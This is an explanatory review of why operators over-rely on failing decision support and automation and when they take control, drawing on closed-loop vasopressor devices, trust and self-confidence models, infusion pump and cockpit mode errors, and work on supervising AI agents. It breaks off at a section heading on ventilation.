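# Over-reliance on failing AI decision support and how operators' mental models shape whether they intervene

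## What it means to over-rely on a failing tool

Decision support is any tool that recommends, ranks, drafts or carries out part of a decision for which a person remains responsible. An operator, such as a physician, nurse, pilot or engineer who uses or supervises the tool, over-relies on it by following it, or continuing to use it, when they would do better without it. Researchers have studied over-reliance in hospitals, cockpits, cars and control rooms, and more recently among people who write and program with AI. Much of this work concerns operators' mental models, which are their beliefs about what the tool does, how it works and when it goes wrong.

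### A blood pressure that drifts

Intensive care patients whose blood pressure has fallen too low often receive norepinephrine, a vasopressor, which raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. A nurse usually reads the monitor and sets the infusion pump by hand, which is slow. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, an engineering paper, cites a study in which intensive care nurses with detailed dosing instructions took a median of 32 minutes to reach their goals.

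In a closed-loop system, a sensor measures blood pressure, an algorithm compares it with a target, and a pump adjusts the drug dose automatically. The systematic review *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* counts a system as closed-loop if it can adjust the drug in real time to hold a preset mean arterial pressure.

Suppose a clinician has set a closed-loop vasopressor device, which measures blood pressure through a finger cuff, to hold a mean pressure of 65 mmHg. The reading stays close to 65 for two hours, then falls to 62, 59 and 57. The pump raises the dose each time, and no alarm sounds. The clinician can wait, raise the target, or stop the loop and set the dose by hand. Waiting can be reasonable because a change in a norepinephrine infusion takes three to five minutes to affect the pressure, according to Felippe, Dias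 and colleagues (2026) in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*.

Persisting means continuing to use the automation after it has begun to fail, including by retrying or adjusting it, so waiting and changing the target both count. Taking control means stopping the automation and doing the task directly, such as by setting the dose by hand.

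Persisting with the tool is sometimes the better choice. In the surgical and intensive care studies that Felippe and colleagues review, hypotension (low blood pressure) stayed below 2% under closed-loop control, against 12–26% under manual control, so a clinician who switches off a sound loop may lose that benefit. But the same review describes sensor drift, a gradual bias in the measured pressure that can leave a patient over- or under-treated while the control curve looks smooth. Such drift is a silent failure, meaning that the tool gives no warning of it. If the cuff in the example has begun to read too low, the patient never needed the extra drug, and the true pressure may now be well above the target.

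### From advice to automatic action

Unlike the infusion device, most decision support does not act without the user's approval. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists alerts and reminders, order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for a condition), patient data summaries, documentation templates and diagnostic support as examples of decision support. US law exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

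For blood pressure control, Felippe and colleagues describe a range from advisory systems, through systems that wait for a clinician to confirm each change, to highly autonomous controllers with an emergency override. Requiring confirmation means a person approves every dose, but it adds delay and extra work.

The typical mistake changes along this range. A clinician who confirms a wrong dose makes a commission error (acting on the tool's wrong advice). One who leaves a drifting cuff alone because no alarm has sounded makes an omission error (failing to act because the tool gave no prompt).

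Operators can also under-rely on a tool, by ignoring it or switching it off when they would do better with it. Whether they would do better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which online workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting right advice, lost 16 for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for overriding Marvin. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting pays on average 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than 0.8. So a worker who keeps accepting a kind of advice that is right three times in four is over-relying on Marvin.

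### Complacency and automation bias

Two habits lead operators into over-reliance, and people often confuse them. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), written for makers of devices like the one above, defines complacency as monitoring a technology less regularly or less vigilantly because one suspects error less and believes more strongly in its accuracy. Automation bias is giving a tool's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. A complacent clinician does not look at the monitor for twenty minutes, while a clinician with automation bias looks, gets a healthy pressure from a separate arm cuff, and still acts on the monitor's low reading.

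Automation bias and complacency are not fully distinct. The FDA defines automation bias as giving greater belief to automated information "without verification", and skipping verification is also a lapse in monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on both, concludes that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central role. Complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated task for the operator's attention. Both experts and novices showed complacency and automation bias.

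The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says in a brief that people monitor automation poorly, especially when it is highly reliable, so clinicians may miss the few errors a good tool makes. The distinction between failing to monitor a tool and believing what it shows still matters, because an alarm or a scheduled check can get a complacent operator to look at the screen again but probably does little for an operator who has already looked and believed it.

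### The operator's picture of the tool

An operator's mental model of a tool partly determines how closely they watch it and how they interpret a strange reading. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a mental model as a person's internal representation of a system, built from interaction with it and from earlier knowledge and expectations. Small errors in the model can have serious consequences. In their example, a user who wrongly believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore (a list of files for the version-control program Git to skip) may send sensitive data to an outside company.

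*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between functional and structural mental models. An operator with a functional mental model knows what a tool does and how to use it. With the infusion device, that means knowing how to set the target, read the display and stop the loop. An operator with a structural mental model also knows how the tool works inside. A clinician with this model would know that a finger cuff can lose its signal when the blood vessels narrow, and that norepinephrine narrows them. They might also know that many of these controllers add up past errors, so the dose can overshoot after the sensor drops out for a while.

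In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Vaughan (2023) make much the same distinction, between functional and mechanistic understanding. They warn that people with flawed mental models of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) may rely on these systems too much or too little.

Researchers can't inspect a mental model directly, so they interview people, ask them to think aloud, or have them predict what the system will do next or draw how it works. Sanchez and colleagues point out that these methods assume different things about what a mental model is, which makes their results hard to compare. For example, a nurse could draw the control loop perfectly and still be poor at predicting its next mistake.

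To decide whether to step in, an operator mainly needs to predict when the tool will be wrong. The error boundary is the line between the cases a tool handles well and those it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues write it as a function *f*, which is true for an input *x* if the tool's output *h*(*x*) is correct and false if it is not. The operator's mental model is a second function, *m*, which sorts cases by whether the operator trusts the tool. It can use only the features that the operator sees, which may differ from the tool's. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips medication, which the electronic record lacks, while the tool may have newer test results. Where *m* and *f* differ, the operator accepts wrong advice or overrides correct advice.

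One worker's log from the Marvin game illustrates how such a model forms. Marvin erred on small circles. The worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, but kept losing money on small blue ones before learning to override them too. Only after another mistake on a small red circle did the worker realise that colour didn't matter.

Marvin's weakness stayed the same, but a failing tool is harder to model because its error boundary moves. When a blood pressure cuff has read well for two hours and then starts to drift, a clinician's accurate mental model of it can become wrong within ten minutes, even though the clinician hasn't forgotten or misunderstood anything.

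### Wrong about the tool, or wrong about the patient

The falling numbers in the example have several possible causes. The patient may be bleeding, in which case the device is working and the patient needs more than a vasopressor. The cuff may have drifted. Or a command may have failed to reach the pump, so the patient is not getting the dose shown on the screen. Felippe and colleagues stress that faults in the sensor, the algorithm and the connection to the pump can all produce the same pressure curve. The FDA likewise separates patient-related from device-related hazards, and warns that users who interact less with the patient and the device may no longer fully understand either one.

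Two clinicians can therefore leave the same drifting loop running for different reasons. One knows that finger cuffs work poorly on cold, constricted hands but has not touched this patient's hand. This clinician understands the tool but has not assessed the patient properly. The other has felt the cold hand and does not know that it affects the cuff. Training on finger cuffs would help only the second clinician. If a study records only whether clinicians intervened, researchers cannot tell these cases apart.

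A clinician can also be mistaken about the device's state, which is called mode confusion. For example, they may believe the loop is still running after it has detected a fault and stopped.

### Three measures and what they leave out

The most direct measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that operators follow. Experimenters mix wrong recommendations with right ones and count how many of the wrong ones participants accept. This measure excludes responses to right advice, so an operator who rejects everything gets a perfect score. It can also overstate the tool's influence, since some participants would have made the same mistake unaided.

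Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Over-Relying on Reliance*. Clinicians may follow one part of a recommendation and leave the rest, so reliance is not a choice between accepting and rejecting. A wrong diagnosis from the tool may also prompt a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient, but a simple count would still record the clinician as misled.

When a device runs continuously, researchers can measure the time from the start of a failure to the moment the operator takes control. But if the device drifts slowly, it is hard to tell when the failure began, let alone when a careful person could have noticed it. The measured time also includes both noticing the failure and deciding what to do, so a ten-minute delay could be nine minutes of not looking and one of thinking, or the reverse. Operators who never take control have no time to record,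 and an average that leaves them out makes the group look better than it was. Felippe and colleagues found that studies of vasopressor systems often describe takeover delays and the burden of overrides in words instead of measuring them.

The share of unneeded interventions is the fraction of all overrides and takeovers that happened while the tool was working properly. It captures under-reliance, which the other two measures do not, but it leaves out every failure where nobody intervened. It also judges interventions in hindsight. If a clinician stops the loop to check a suspicious cuff, finds nothing wrong and restarts the loop, the intervention counts as unneeded even though it was arguably sensible.

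Instead of these figures, a hospital's logs may contain only the override rate, which is the share of all recommendations that clinicians reject. A low rate does not necessarily mean over-reliance, as some invented counts show. Three wards each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 50 of them.

| Ward | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Override rate | Wrong advice followed | Unneeded interventions |
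|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 38 | 12 | 5% | 2 of 40 (5%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| B | 200 | 40 | 10 | 5% | 160 of 200 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| C | 40 | 4 | 46 | 5% | 36 of 40 (90%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |

Ward A's clinicians seldom override their tool because it is seldom wrong, and they catch nearly every error it makes. Ward B has a much worse tool and follows most of its bad advice. Ward C's tool is as accurate as Ward A's, but its clinicians override it in the wrong places, so they seem to both over-rely and under-rely on it. Even Ward B's 80% does not prove over-reliance. Over-reliance means that the clinicians would have done better without the tool, and showing that requires observing how they decide the same cases alone.

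### Expecting, noticing, weighing and acting

An operator who takes control at the right moment has completed four steps. Before anything goes wrong, the operator expects certain behaviour, because the mental model gives some idea of how the tool should behave and where it might fail. The operator then notices that the tool's behaviour no longer fits, weighs the likely results of continuing to rely on the tool against those of taking control, and acts on the choice. Acting requires time, a control that works and enough practice to do the job by hand. Skill can fade without that practice, and the FDA lists skill degradation among the hazards of closed-loop devices because clinicians who leave their decisions to automation may lose the ability to make them.

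Rismani and colleagues, drawing on the European Union's AI Act, describe human oversight as the ability to notice, question and intervene when outputs may be inappropriate or harmful. Their description includes every step except expecting, which is where the operator's mental model first matters.

An observer can see that the loop is still running, but not which step led the clinician to persist. The clinician with the falling reading may have assumed that cuffs do not drift, or may not have looked. They may have looked and judged that five more minutes of automatic control were safer than starting over by hand, which could be correct. Or they may have wanted to take over but been unsure how.

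## How an operator weighs persisting against taking control

Suppose the clinician has noticed the falling pressure readings and is deciding whether to stop the loop. Stopping it is a mistake if the device is working properly, and leaving it on is a mistake if the cuff has drifted. The clinician doesn't know which is true, so the better choice depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm each mistake would do.

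### A threshold for taking control

Let *p* be the probability that the tool is failing, given everything the operator has seen. Let *U* be the extra harm from taking over when the tool is working, and *F* the extra harm from persisting when it is failing, each compared with the right choice.

An operator who takes control pays *U* only if the tool was sound, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *U*. An operator who persists pays *F* only if the tool was failing, so the expected cost is *p* × *F*. Taking control is better when

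*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *U*.

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *F* gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *U* / *F*.

The operator should take control when the odds that the tool is failing exceed the loss from an unneeded takeover divided by the loss from persisting with a failing tool.

If an unneeded takeover causes 1 unit of harm and persisting in a failure causes 3, the operator should take over once the odds of a failure reach 1/3, or a probability of 25%. This is well before a failure becomes the more likely explanation. The 80% cut-off in the Marvin game follows from the same rule, with costs of 4 and 16 cents.

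### Three operators and the same readings

By Bayes' rule, each new reading multiplies the odds that the tool is failing by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the reading is if the tool is failing than if it is working properly.

Suppose the clinician begins with a 5% chance that the cuff has failed. The odds of failure are then 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Each low reading is four times as likely if the cuff has failed as if it is working. After one low reading the odds are about 0.21, which is still below the threshold of 1/3 for taking control. After two they are about 0.84, so the clinician takes control.

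A second clinician agrees about the readings but puts the starting chance of failure at 0.5%. A third starts at 5% but thinks each low reading is only 1.5 times as likely with a failure as without one.

| Low readings | Starts at 5%, ratio 4 | Starts at 0.5%, ratio 4 | Starts at 5%, ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | 0.005 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.211 | 0.020 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.842 (takes control) | 0.080 | 0.118 |
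| 3 | – | 0.322 | 0.178 |
| 4 | – | 1.286 (takes control) | 0.266 |
| 5 | – | – | 0.400 (takes control) |

If the first clinician's figures are right, the other two have inaccurate mental models. The clinician who waits for the fourth reading is wrong about how often the tool fails, while the one who waits for the fifth is wrong about what a failure looks like, perhaps because they don't know that a finger cuff can drift and so attribute a low reading to the patient's condition.

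Misjudging the readings can do more damage than misjudging the starting chance. A starting chance that is ten times too low adds a fixed delay, about 1.7 readings here. An operator who assumes a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 4 needs about 3.4 times as many readings, so the delay grows as the threshold rises.

The arithmetic treats every reading as separate evidence. But two readings taken ten seconds apart from the same cuff mostly repeat each other, so a clinician who multiplied by four each time would stop the loop too soon. The rule also leaves out a third option, spending a minute checking the pressure with an arm cuff. A check that quick is often better than guessing whether to persist or take control.

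### Where the costs come from

The harm added by each mistake depends partly on the operator's skill at manual control. Suppose the patient suffers no harm under a sound loop, 4 units under a failing one, and 1 unit when this clinician sets the dose by hand. An unneeded takeover then adds 1 − 0 = 1 unit of harm, and persisting in a failure adds 4 − 1 = 3, as in the example. If the clinician is out of practice and manual control does 2 units of harm, each mistake adds 2 units. The threshold rises to odds of 1, and this clinician should wait for the third reading.

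The clinician should therefore take control when the expected harm under the loop, 4*p*, exceeds the harm they would do by hand.

Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman used an expected-value analysis of this kind to decide whether a person or a machine should handle a simple failure-detection task. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, note that such an analysis identifies the best choice but doesn't describe how people choose.

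### Trust and self-confidence

People at a control panel have a sense of how far they trust the automation and how well they could do the job themselves, but they seldom calculate odds. John Lee and Neville Moray found that these two feelings together are a strong predictor of who uses automatic control.

Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run its controllers automatically or manually, and they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. In the first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials. In the second, trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. The third gave similar results with different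 faults, and operators' biases matched their general attitudes towards automation.

Operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it did not. Gao and Lee add that operators seldom used both in the same trial. Operators also tended to repeat their previous choice, which is known as inertia. Some of the model's good fit may therefore reflect only this habit.

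Inertia is a mistake only when an operator's trust changes more slowly than the evidence warrants. The first clinician in the table also ignores one bad reading and acts on the second, which is reasonable because one reading is weak evidence.

Later evidence on trust is mixed. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites work by de Vries and colleagues in which the difference between trust and self-confidence strongly predicted who took control, and people were biased towards their own abilities. But a meta-analysis described in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) found no significant correlation between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it. Both results can hold if some people trust a tool highly but trust themselves even more.

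The pasteurisation experiments may also not generalise well. Moray published a related study with Bonnie Muir in 1996. Its entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, lists one attempt to repeat it, from 2021, which failed.

### Extended decision field theory

Gao and Lee built a model that uses trust, self-confidence and inertia to predict when an operator will switch. They started from decision field theory, in which a person's preference shifts as their attention moves between possible outcomes, until one option is preferred strongly enough to be chosen. The original theory covers a single decision, and Gao and Lee extended it to a series of decisions, each of which affects what the operator sees next.

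In their model, preference for automatic control is trust minus self-confidence. At each step *n* it changes as follows:

*P*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *P*(*n* − 1) + *s* × [*A*(*n*) − *M*(*n*)] + *ε*(*n*).

*A* is how capable the operator believes the automation is, *M* is how capable they believe they are at manual control, and *ε* is random noise. *s*, which is between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to new information, so a small *s* means strong inertia. An operator using automatic control switches to manual when *P* falls below −*θ*, and returns to automatic only when *P* rises above +*θ*. Between these thresholds, they stay in their current mode.

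Suppose an operator starts with a preference of 0.3 for the automation, which then fails and becomes worse than manual control by 0.5. Assume the operator sees this clearly, *θ* is 0.27, and the noise is zero. If *s* is 0.5, preference falls to −0.1 and then to −0.3, and the operator takes control at the second step. If *s* is 0.2, preference falls to 0.14, 0.01, −0.09, −0.17, −0.24 and −0.29. This operator trusts themselves more than the automation from the third step but doesn't take control until the sixth.

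A mild failure can go on much longer. If the automation is worse than manual control by only 0.2, preference settles near −0.2 and does not reach −0.27 without random noise. The operator may correctly believe they would do better by hand and still leave the automation on.

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteuriser in a series of four-minute trials. Faults sometimes affected the automatic control and sometimes the manual control. The model explained 74–79% of the variance in how much people used the automation, depending on the condition. However, they had partly chosen the parameters to fit these same data, and they acknowledge that a good fit alone does not confirm a model.

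Their trials of different parameter values show that, in these data, people's reluctance to switch mattered far more than slow-moving trust. In the condition with the 79% fit, removing the threshold reduced the fit to 6%, because the simulated operators kept switching back and forth. Setting *s* to 1, so that trust and self-confidence followed current beliefs without delay, reduced it only to 77%.

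The model also shows why an operator who has taken over may be slow to return to the automation. A controller who ignores a radar display can still see how well it works, but a clinician who has stopped an infusion loop can't see what the loop would have done. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators were slower to return to repaired automation if they could observe its performance only while using it. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why trust recovered quickly in some experiments and not in others.

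Morita, Miwa and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task*, used a faster task to test how people weigh trust in automation against confidence in themselves. Sixty-three people kept a small vehicle on a winding line, either steering with the arrow keys or pressing the space bar to hand over to an automatic controller. Manual and automatic control both dropped some commands. The experimenters varied the share that got through from 30% to 70% for each, giving 25 combinations, and each run lasted 40 seconds. People used the automation more when it was more capable and less when manual control was more capable.

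Morita and colleagues then built simulated drivers that learned from success and failure. A basic version, based only on how well the current mode was working, explained 46% of the variance in how much people used the automation. The best version, which compared trust with self-confidence before switching and added up its rewards over time, explained 94.5%. It still switched more often than people did, perhaps partly because it had no margin like Gao and Lee's *θ* and could switch as soon as trust and self-confidence were equal.

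### The effort of correcting a suggestion

Overriding a tool takes effort, which gives operators a reason not to take control. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this effort on 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. On each screen, workers saw a figure "according to the AI" and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand to control the errors. Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one.

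The workers who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections than the other group. They missed more errors, but they also changed fewer figures that were already correct. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the two did not differ in a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics.

Beck and colleagues attribute the drop in corrections to mental shortcuts. But the threshold rule predicts the same pattern, because a higher *U* means an operator needs stronger evidence before overriding the system. A more serious problem is that the worker has to type the corrections, while missed errors harm someone else. A threshold that is sensible for the worker can therefore be too high for the people who will use the data.

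Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference to that mismatch, although a bonus for accuracy should reduce it. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been doing their best. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. With strong inertia, that first impression would have carried over to the later screens. However, these workers could check every figure against the table, so they had little need for a general impression of the AI. An operator watching a control loop often has nothing comparable to check against.

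General attitudes to AI did matter, as they had in the pasteurisation plant. Some of the workers had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those who viewed it favourably missed more errors and were less accurate than sceptics, though sceptics also changed more figures that were already right. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so the study can't show whether the more trusting workers would have done better alone.

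### When one error leads to another

In the blood pressure example, the cuff has either failed or it hasn't, and each reading helps show which. With AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves), one error can also cause the next. For example, a coding agent may misread a failing test, edit the wrong file, and then be misled by the result.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, work out how a supervisor should respond to errors that cluster in this way. In a simplified form of their model, the rate of errors at time *t* is

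*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + the sum of *φ*(*t* − *t*ₖ) over all past errors,

where *μ* is a baseline rate, *t*ₖ is the time of a past error, and *φ* is the extra risk that the error leaves behind, which fades with time. Suppose the baseline is 0.1 errors an hour, and each error adds 0.4 an hour, an amount that halves every hour. Just after a first error the rate is 0.5, five times the baseline. After three quiet hours it is down to 0.15. A recent error is therefore a reason to take control, and a quiet spell is a reason to hand the task back.

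Records of real agents give this assumption some support. Yan and colleagues analysed coding sessions and a separate set of 950 benchmark runs. In both, models that took account of earlier errors predicted later errors better than models that did not. The coding analysis was small, with 52 errors in the test sessions, and its error labels were provisional.

They then trained a program on simulated projects to decide when a human should take over, how carefully the human should check the work, and when the agent should resume. The program weighed project quality against the cost of human time, the risk from errors and a fee for each handover. When the agent began in charge, the human's share of the time was 46.4% under the standard settings. It fell to 0.9% when errors were half as likely to trigger others, and rose to 73.6% when they were 1.5 times as likely. Raising the cost of human time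 from 0.75 to 1.25 times the standard cut the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7%.

Higher handover fees made the program stay longer with whoever had started in control, whether human or agent. So some reluctance to switch is sensible when switching carries a penalty, and Gao and Lee's *θ* could partly reflect such penalties. But they chose *θ* to match what people did, so we can't use their model to judge whether people's reluctance was worthwhile.

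These simulations included no human supervisors, and the model assumes that a supervisor sees each error promptly. Yan and colleagues point out that when detection is slow, errors can build up before anyone takes over, which may make continuous supervision more valuable.

### Taking control too late or too soon

Some operators persist long after they should take over under the rule. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A case like this doesn't necessarily show that operators weigh the choice badly, because a crew that never notices the drift won't consider taking over.

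The evidence is clearer for cases where people can see that a tool is poor and still use it. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time can be worse than no aid. Yet people often keep using flawed automation to save their attention for other tasks, which Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon compared to clinging to a "concrete life preserver". Pharmer and colleagues similarly describe how people may defer to an aid on hard problems even though they would do better alone.

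Other operators take over too soon, or never hand over at all. Lee and See mention paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers, so the mills lost some of the potential benefit. In an earlier experiment that Pharmer and colleagues describe, students used an aid that was right 87% of the time to steer a simulated ship away from collisions, but they followed it only 71% of the time. If their refusals were unrelated to whether the aid was right, they would have turned the correct way about 66% of the time (0.71 × 0.87 + 0.29 × 0.13), compared with 87% if they had always followed it.

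One reason for such refusals is that people expect automation to be perfect and give its mistakes too much weight. In terms of the rule, they use too high a likelihood ratio. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse task in which the automation's reliability was fixed at 75%. Participants told the true figure underestimated the reliability, while those told it was 90% gave estimates closer to the truth. People also tend to overrate their own ability, especially on tasks that seem easy, which leads them to underestimate the downsides of taking control.

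Harder tasks can make people rely on a tool either more or less, because both the tool and the person make more mistakes. Pharmer and colleagues found that students followed the ship's aid less when collisions were harder to judge, apparently because the aid made more errors on those problems and the students trusted it less. The researchers had expected the students to rely on it more.

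## Tools with distinct automatic and manual modes

With some tools, the operator takes control by switching from an automatic mode to a manual one. The blood pressure loop, autopilots and many ventilators work this way. Researchers could study persistence on such a tool by letting the automatic mode fail, timing how long clinicians take to switch to manual, and asking them what they had thought the device was doing. No study of infusion, ventilation, anaesthesia, imaging or defibrillation appears to have done all of this.

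Trials of closed-loop devices mostly test whether the device performs as well as a clinician, not how clinicians decide whether to switch it off. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, for example, found a controller no worse than anaesthetists at managing sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation. In *Fluid resuscitation based on dynamic predictors of fluid responsiveness* (Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues, 2011), 20 anaesthetists treated a simulated patient who lost two litres of blood in 20 minutes. A week later they treated the same case, but a closed loop secretly gave the fluids and the simulator ignored the doctors' own fluid orders. The loop intervened early, but the study couldn't test whether doctors would switch it off because they didn't know it was running.

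The best clinical evidence about what doctors believed comes from incidents in operating theatres.

### Pumps that ran when doctors thought they were off

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a series of incidents with an automatic infusion controller in heart surgery. The doctor set a target in drops per minute. The device counted the drops falling through a chamber and adjusted the flow to match. If it couldn't regulate the flow, it was supposed to stop and sound an alarm. An anaesthetist might have six of these ready, holding different drugs for blood pressure and heart rate.

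In each incident, faulty assembly or a device problem caused the device to deliver a drug when it should have been off or halted, and the display showed little or no sign of it. The doctors saw the patient's condition change but thought the device was delivering nothing, so they did not identify it as the cause. They treated the changes with other therapies and did not intervene on the pump. No patient was harmed.

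Bayes' rule shows why more evidence may not correct such a belief. A doctor who is certain that the pump is off puts the odds that it is the cause at zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Another strange blood pressure reading won't change this unless something first makes the doctor doubt that the pump is off.

This device gave doctors few reasons for doubt. Alarms were common, and the same problem could produce different messages depending on the operating mode, which the display did not show. After a series of alarms, doctors could hardly tell whether any drug had flowed between them. Most alarms came while the patient was being weaned off the heart-lung machine, when the doctors were busiest. Users knew the device was awkward to set up and tried to protect themselves, largely without success.

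Investigators learned what the doctors had believed by interviewing them afterwards, when memory and hindsight may have affected their answers. They also started from incidents that somebody had recognised, so the series can't show how often doctors make this mistake or how long it usually lasts.

In a later case, a mode change directly caused an overdose. Nemeth, Conran and colleagues, in *How Infusion Device Interface Design Contributes to Adverse Events*, describe a trainee doctor who had to give the sedative dexmedetomidine, which was not in the pump's drug library, at 4 micrograms per kilogram per hour. The trainee considered using the library's settings for sufentanil, an opioid with similar specifications, but the senior doctor objected that colleagues might then think the patient was receiving sufentanil.

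The pump had no button for clearing the old program, so the trainee switched it off and on again, expecting the dose units to stay the same. The trainee then chose the drug calculation mode to enter the patient's weight. This mode changed the units from micrograms per kilogram per hour to micrograms per kilogram per minute, without indicating the change. For a 70 kg patient, the intended dose was 280 micrograms an hour, but the pump was now set to give 16,800.

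The senior doctor noticed that the patient's heart had slowed and that the syringe was much emptier than it should have been, and the two doctors reversed the overdose. The screen still showed the number the trainee had meant to enter, so checking it again might not have helped. The level in the syringe was better evidence because it did not depend on the pump's settings.

### From a missed mode change to a wrong action

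Mode confusion leads to a mode error when the operator does something that suits the mode they think the tool is in but not its actual mode. Woods and colleagues give the example of a digital alarm clock. An old clock with hands might ring a few minutes early or late, but someone who confuses AM with PM on a digital clock will set the alarm wrong by exactly 12 hours.

On a simple device, the mode changes only when the user changes it, and errors occur only when the user acts. Advanced automation can change mode by itself, for instance when an aircraft reaches a preset altitude, and can then carry out a long sequence of actions without further commands. An operator who misses the change can therefore make an omission error by letting the automation continue. Researchers call it an automation surprise when the automation then does something the operator did not expect.

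Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied these surprises among airline pilots using flight management computers, which can control an aircraft from shortly after take-off until landing. Pilots had at least five ways to change altitude through the computer. They missed mode changes they had not directly commanded, particularly during busy descents and approaches.

Woods and colleagues trace how one such change contributed to the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore:

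1. During the approach, the aircraft came within 200 feet of an altitude that the pilot had entered earlier. This put the automation into a mode called altitude acquisition.
2. The pilot selected a lower altitude. In altitude acquisition mode, that selection also activated another mode, open descent.
3. The pilot may not have realised how close the aircraft was to the earlier altitude. If so, he had no reason to expect a mode change and may not have checked the display for one.
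4. The pilot needed a mode that held the aircraft's speed by adjusting engine thrust. Open descent left the engines at idle and held the speed by pitching the nose up or down.
5. With so little thrust, the aircraft could not hold both its speed and its descent path. The flight director, a display that guides the pilot's steering, directed him well below the path to keep up the speed.
6. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

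There were at least five ways to activate open descent, and three of them did not involve selecting it. A pilot could therefore know exactly what open descent did and still enter it by accident. To avoid the accident, the pilot had to know what triggered the mode or notice the new label on the display.

A mode can also change the meaning of a number. In the 1992 crash near Strasbourg, the pilot appears to have entered 33 to mean a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the automation was in a different descent mode, in which 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended roughly four times as fast as intended. The two settings looked almost the same on the display, and the pilot had to read a small label to tell them apart.

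Operators sometimes can't tell what state a machine is in, even if they read its display carefully. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed six people. In two of the accidents, according to *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013), the operator had finished entering the patient's data and then gone back to edit it before starting treatment. The paper uses formal logic to work out what an operator needed to know to supervise the machine safely, and shows that a change to the interface could supply this knowledge, which operators would not have gained by paying more attention.

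To correct some abnormal heart rhythms, an emergency team uses a defibrillator to give a shock timed to the heartbeat, which requires switching on the synchronised mode. Many defibrillators leave this mode after each shock, so the team must switch it on again before the next one. *What Mistakes Can Be Made When Performing the Electrical Cardioversion Procedure?* examined how teams handled this in simulated cases at emergency medicine championships. In 2015, 34 of the 36 teams that chose the procedure switched on synchronised mode before the first shock, and in 2019 all 27 did. But with each further shock, more teams failed to switch it on again.

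Nearly all of these teams had just used the mode, so they knew it existed. The counts don't show whether they thought it was still on or forgot to turn it back on while busy. The study suggests that defibrillators could stay in synchronised mode after a shock, which would make this mistake less likely. However, if the shock sends the heart into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm without proper beats, the team needs to give an untimed shock immediately, and a device still in synchronised mode might delay it.

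### What nurses watch during automatic ventilation

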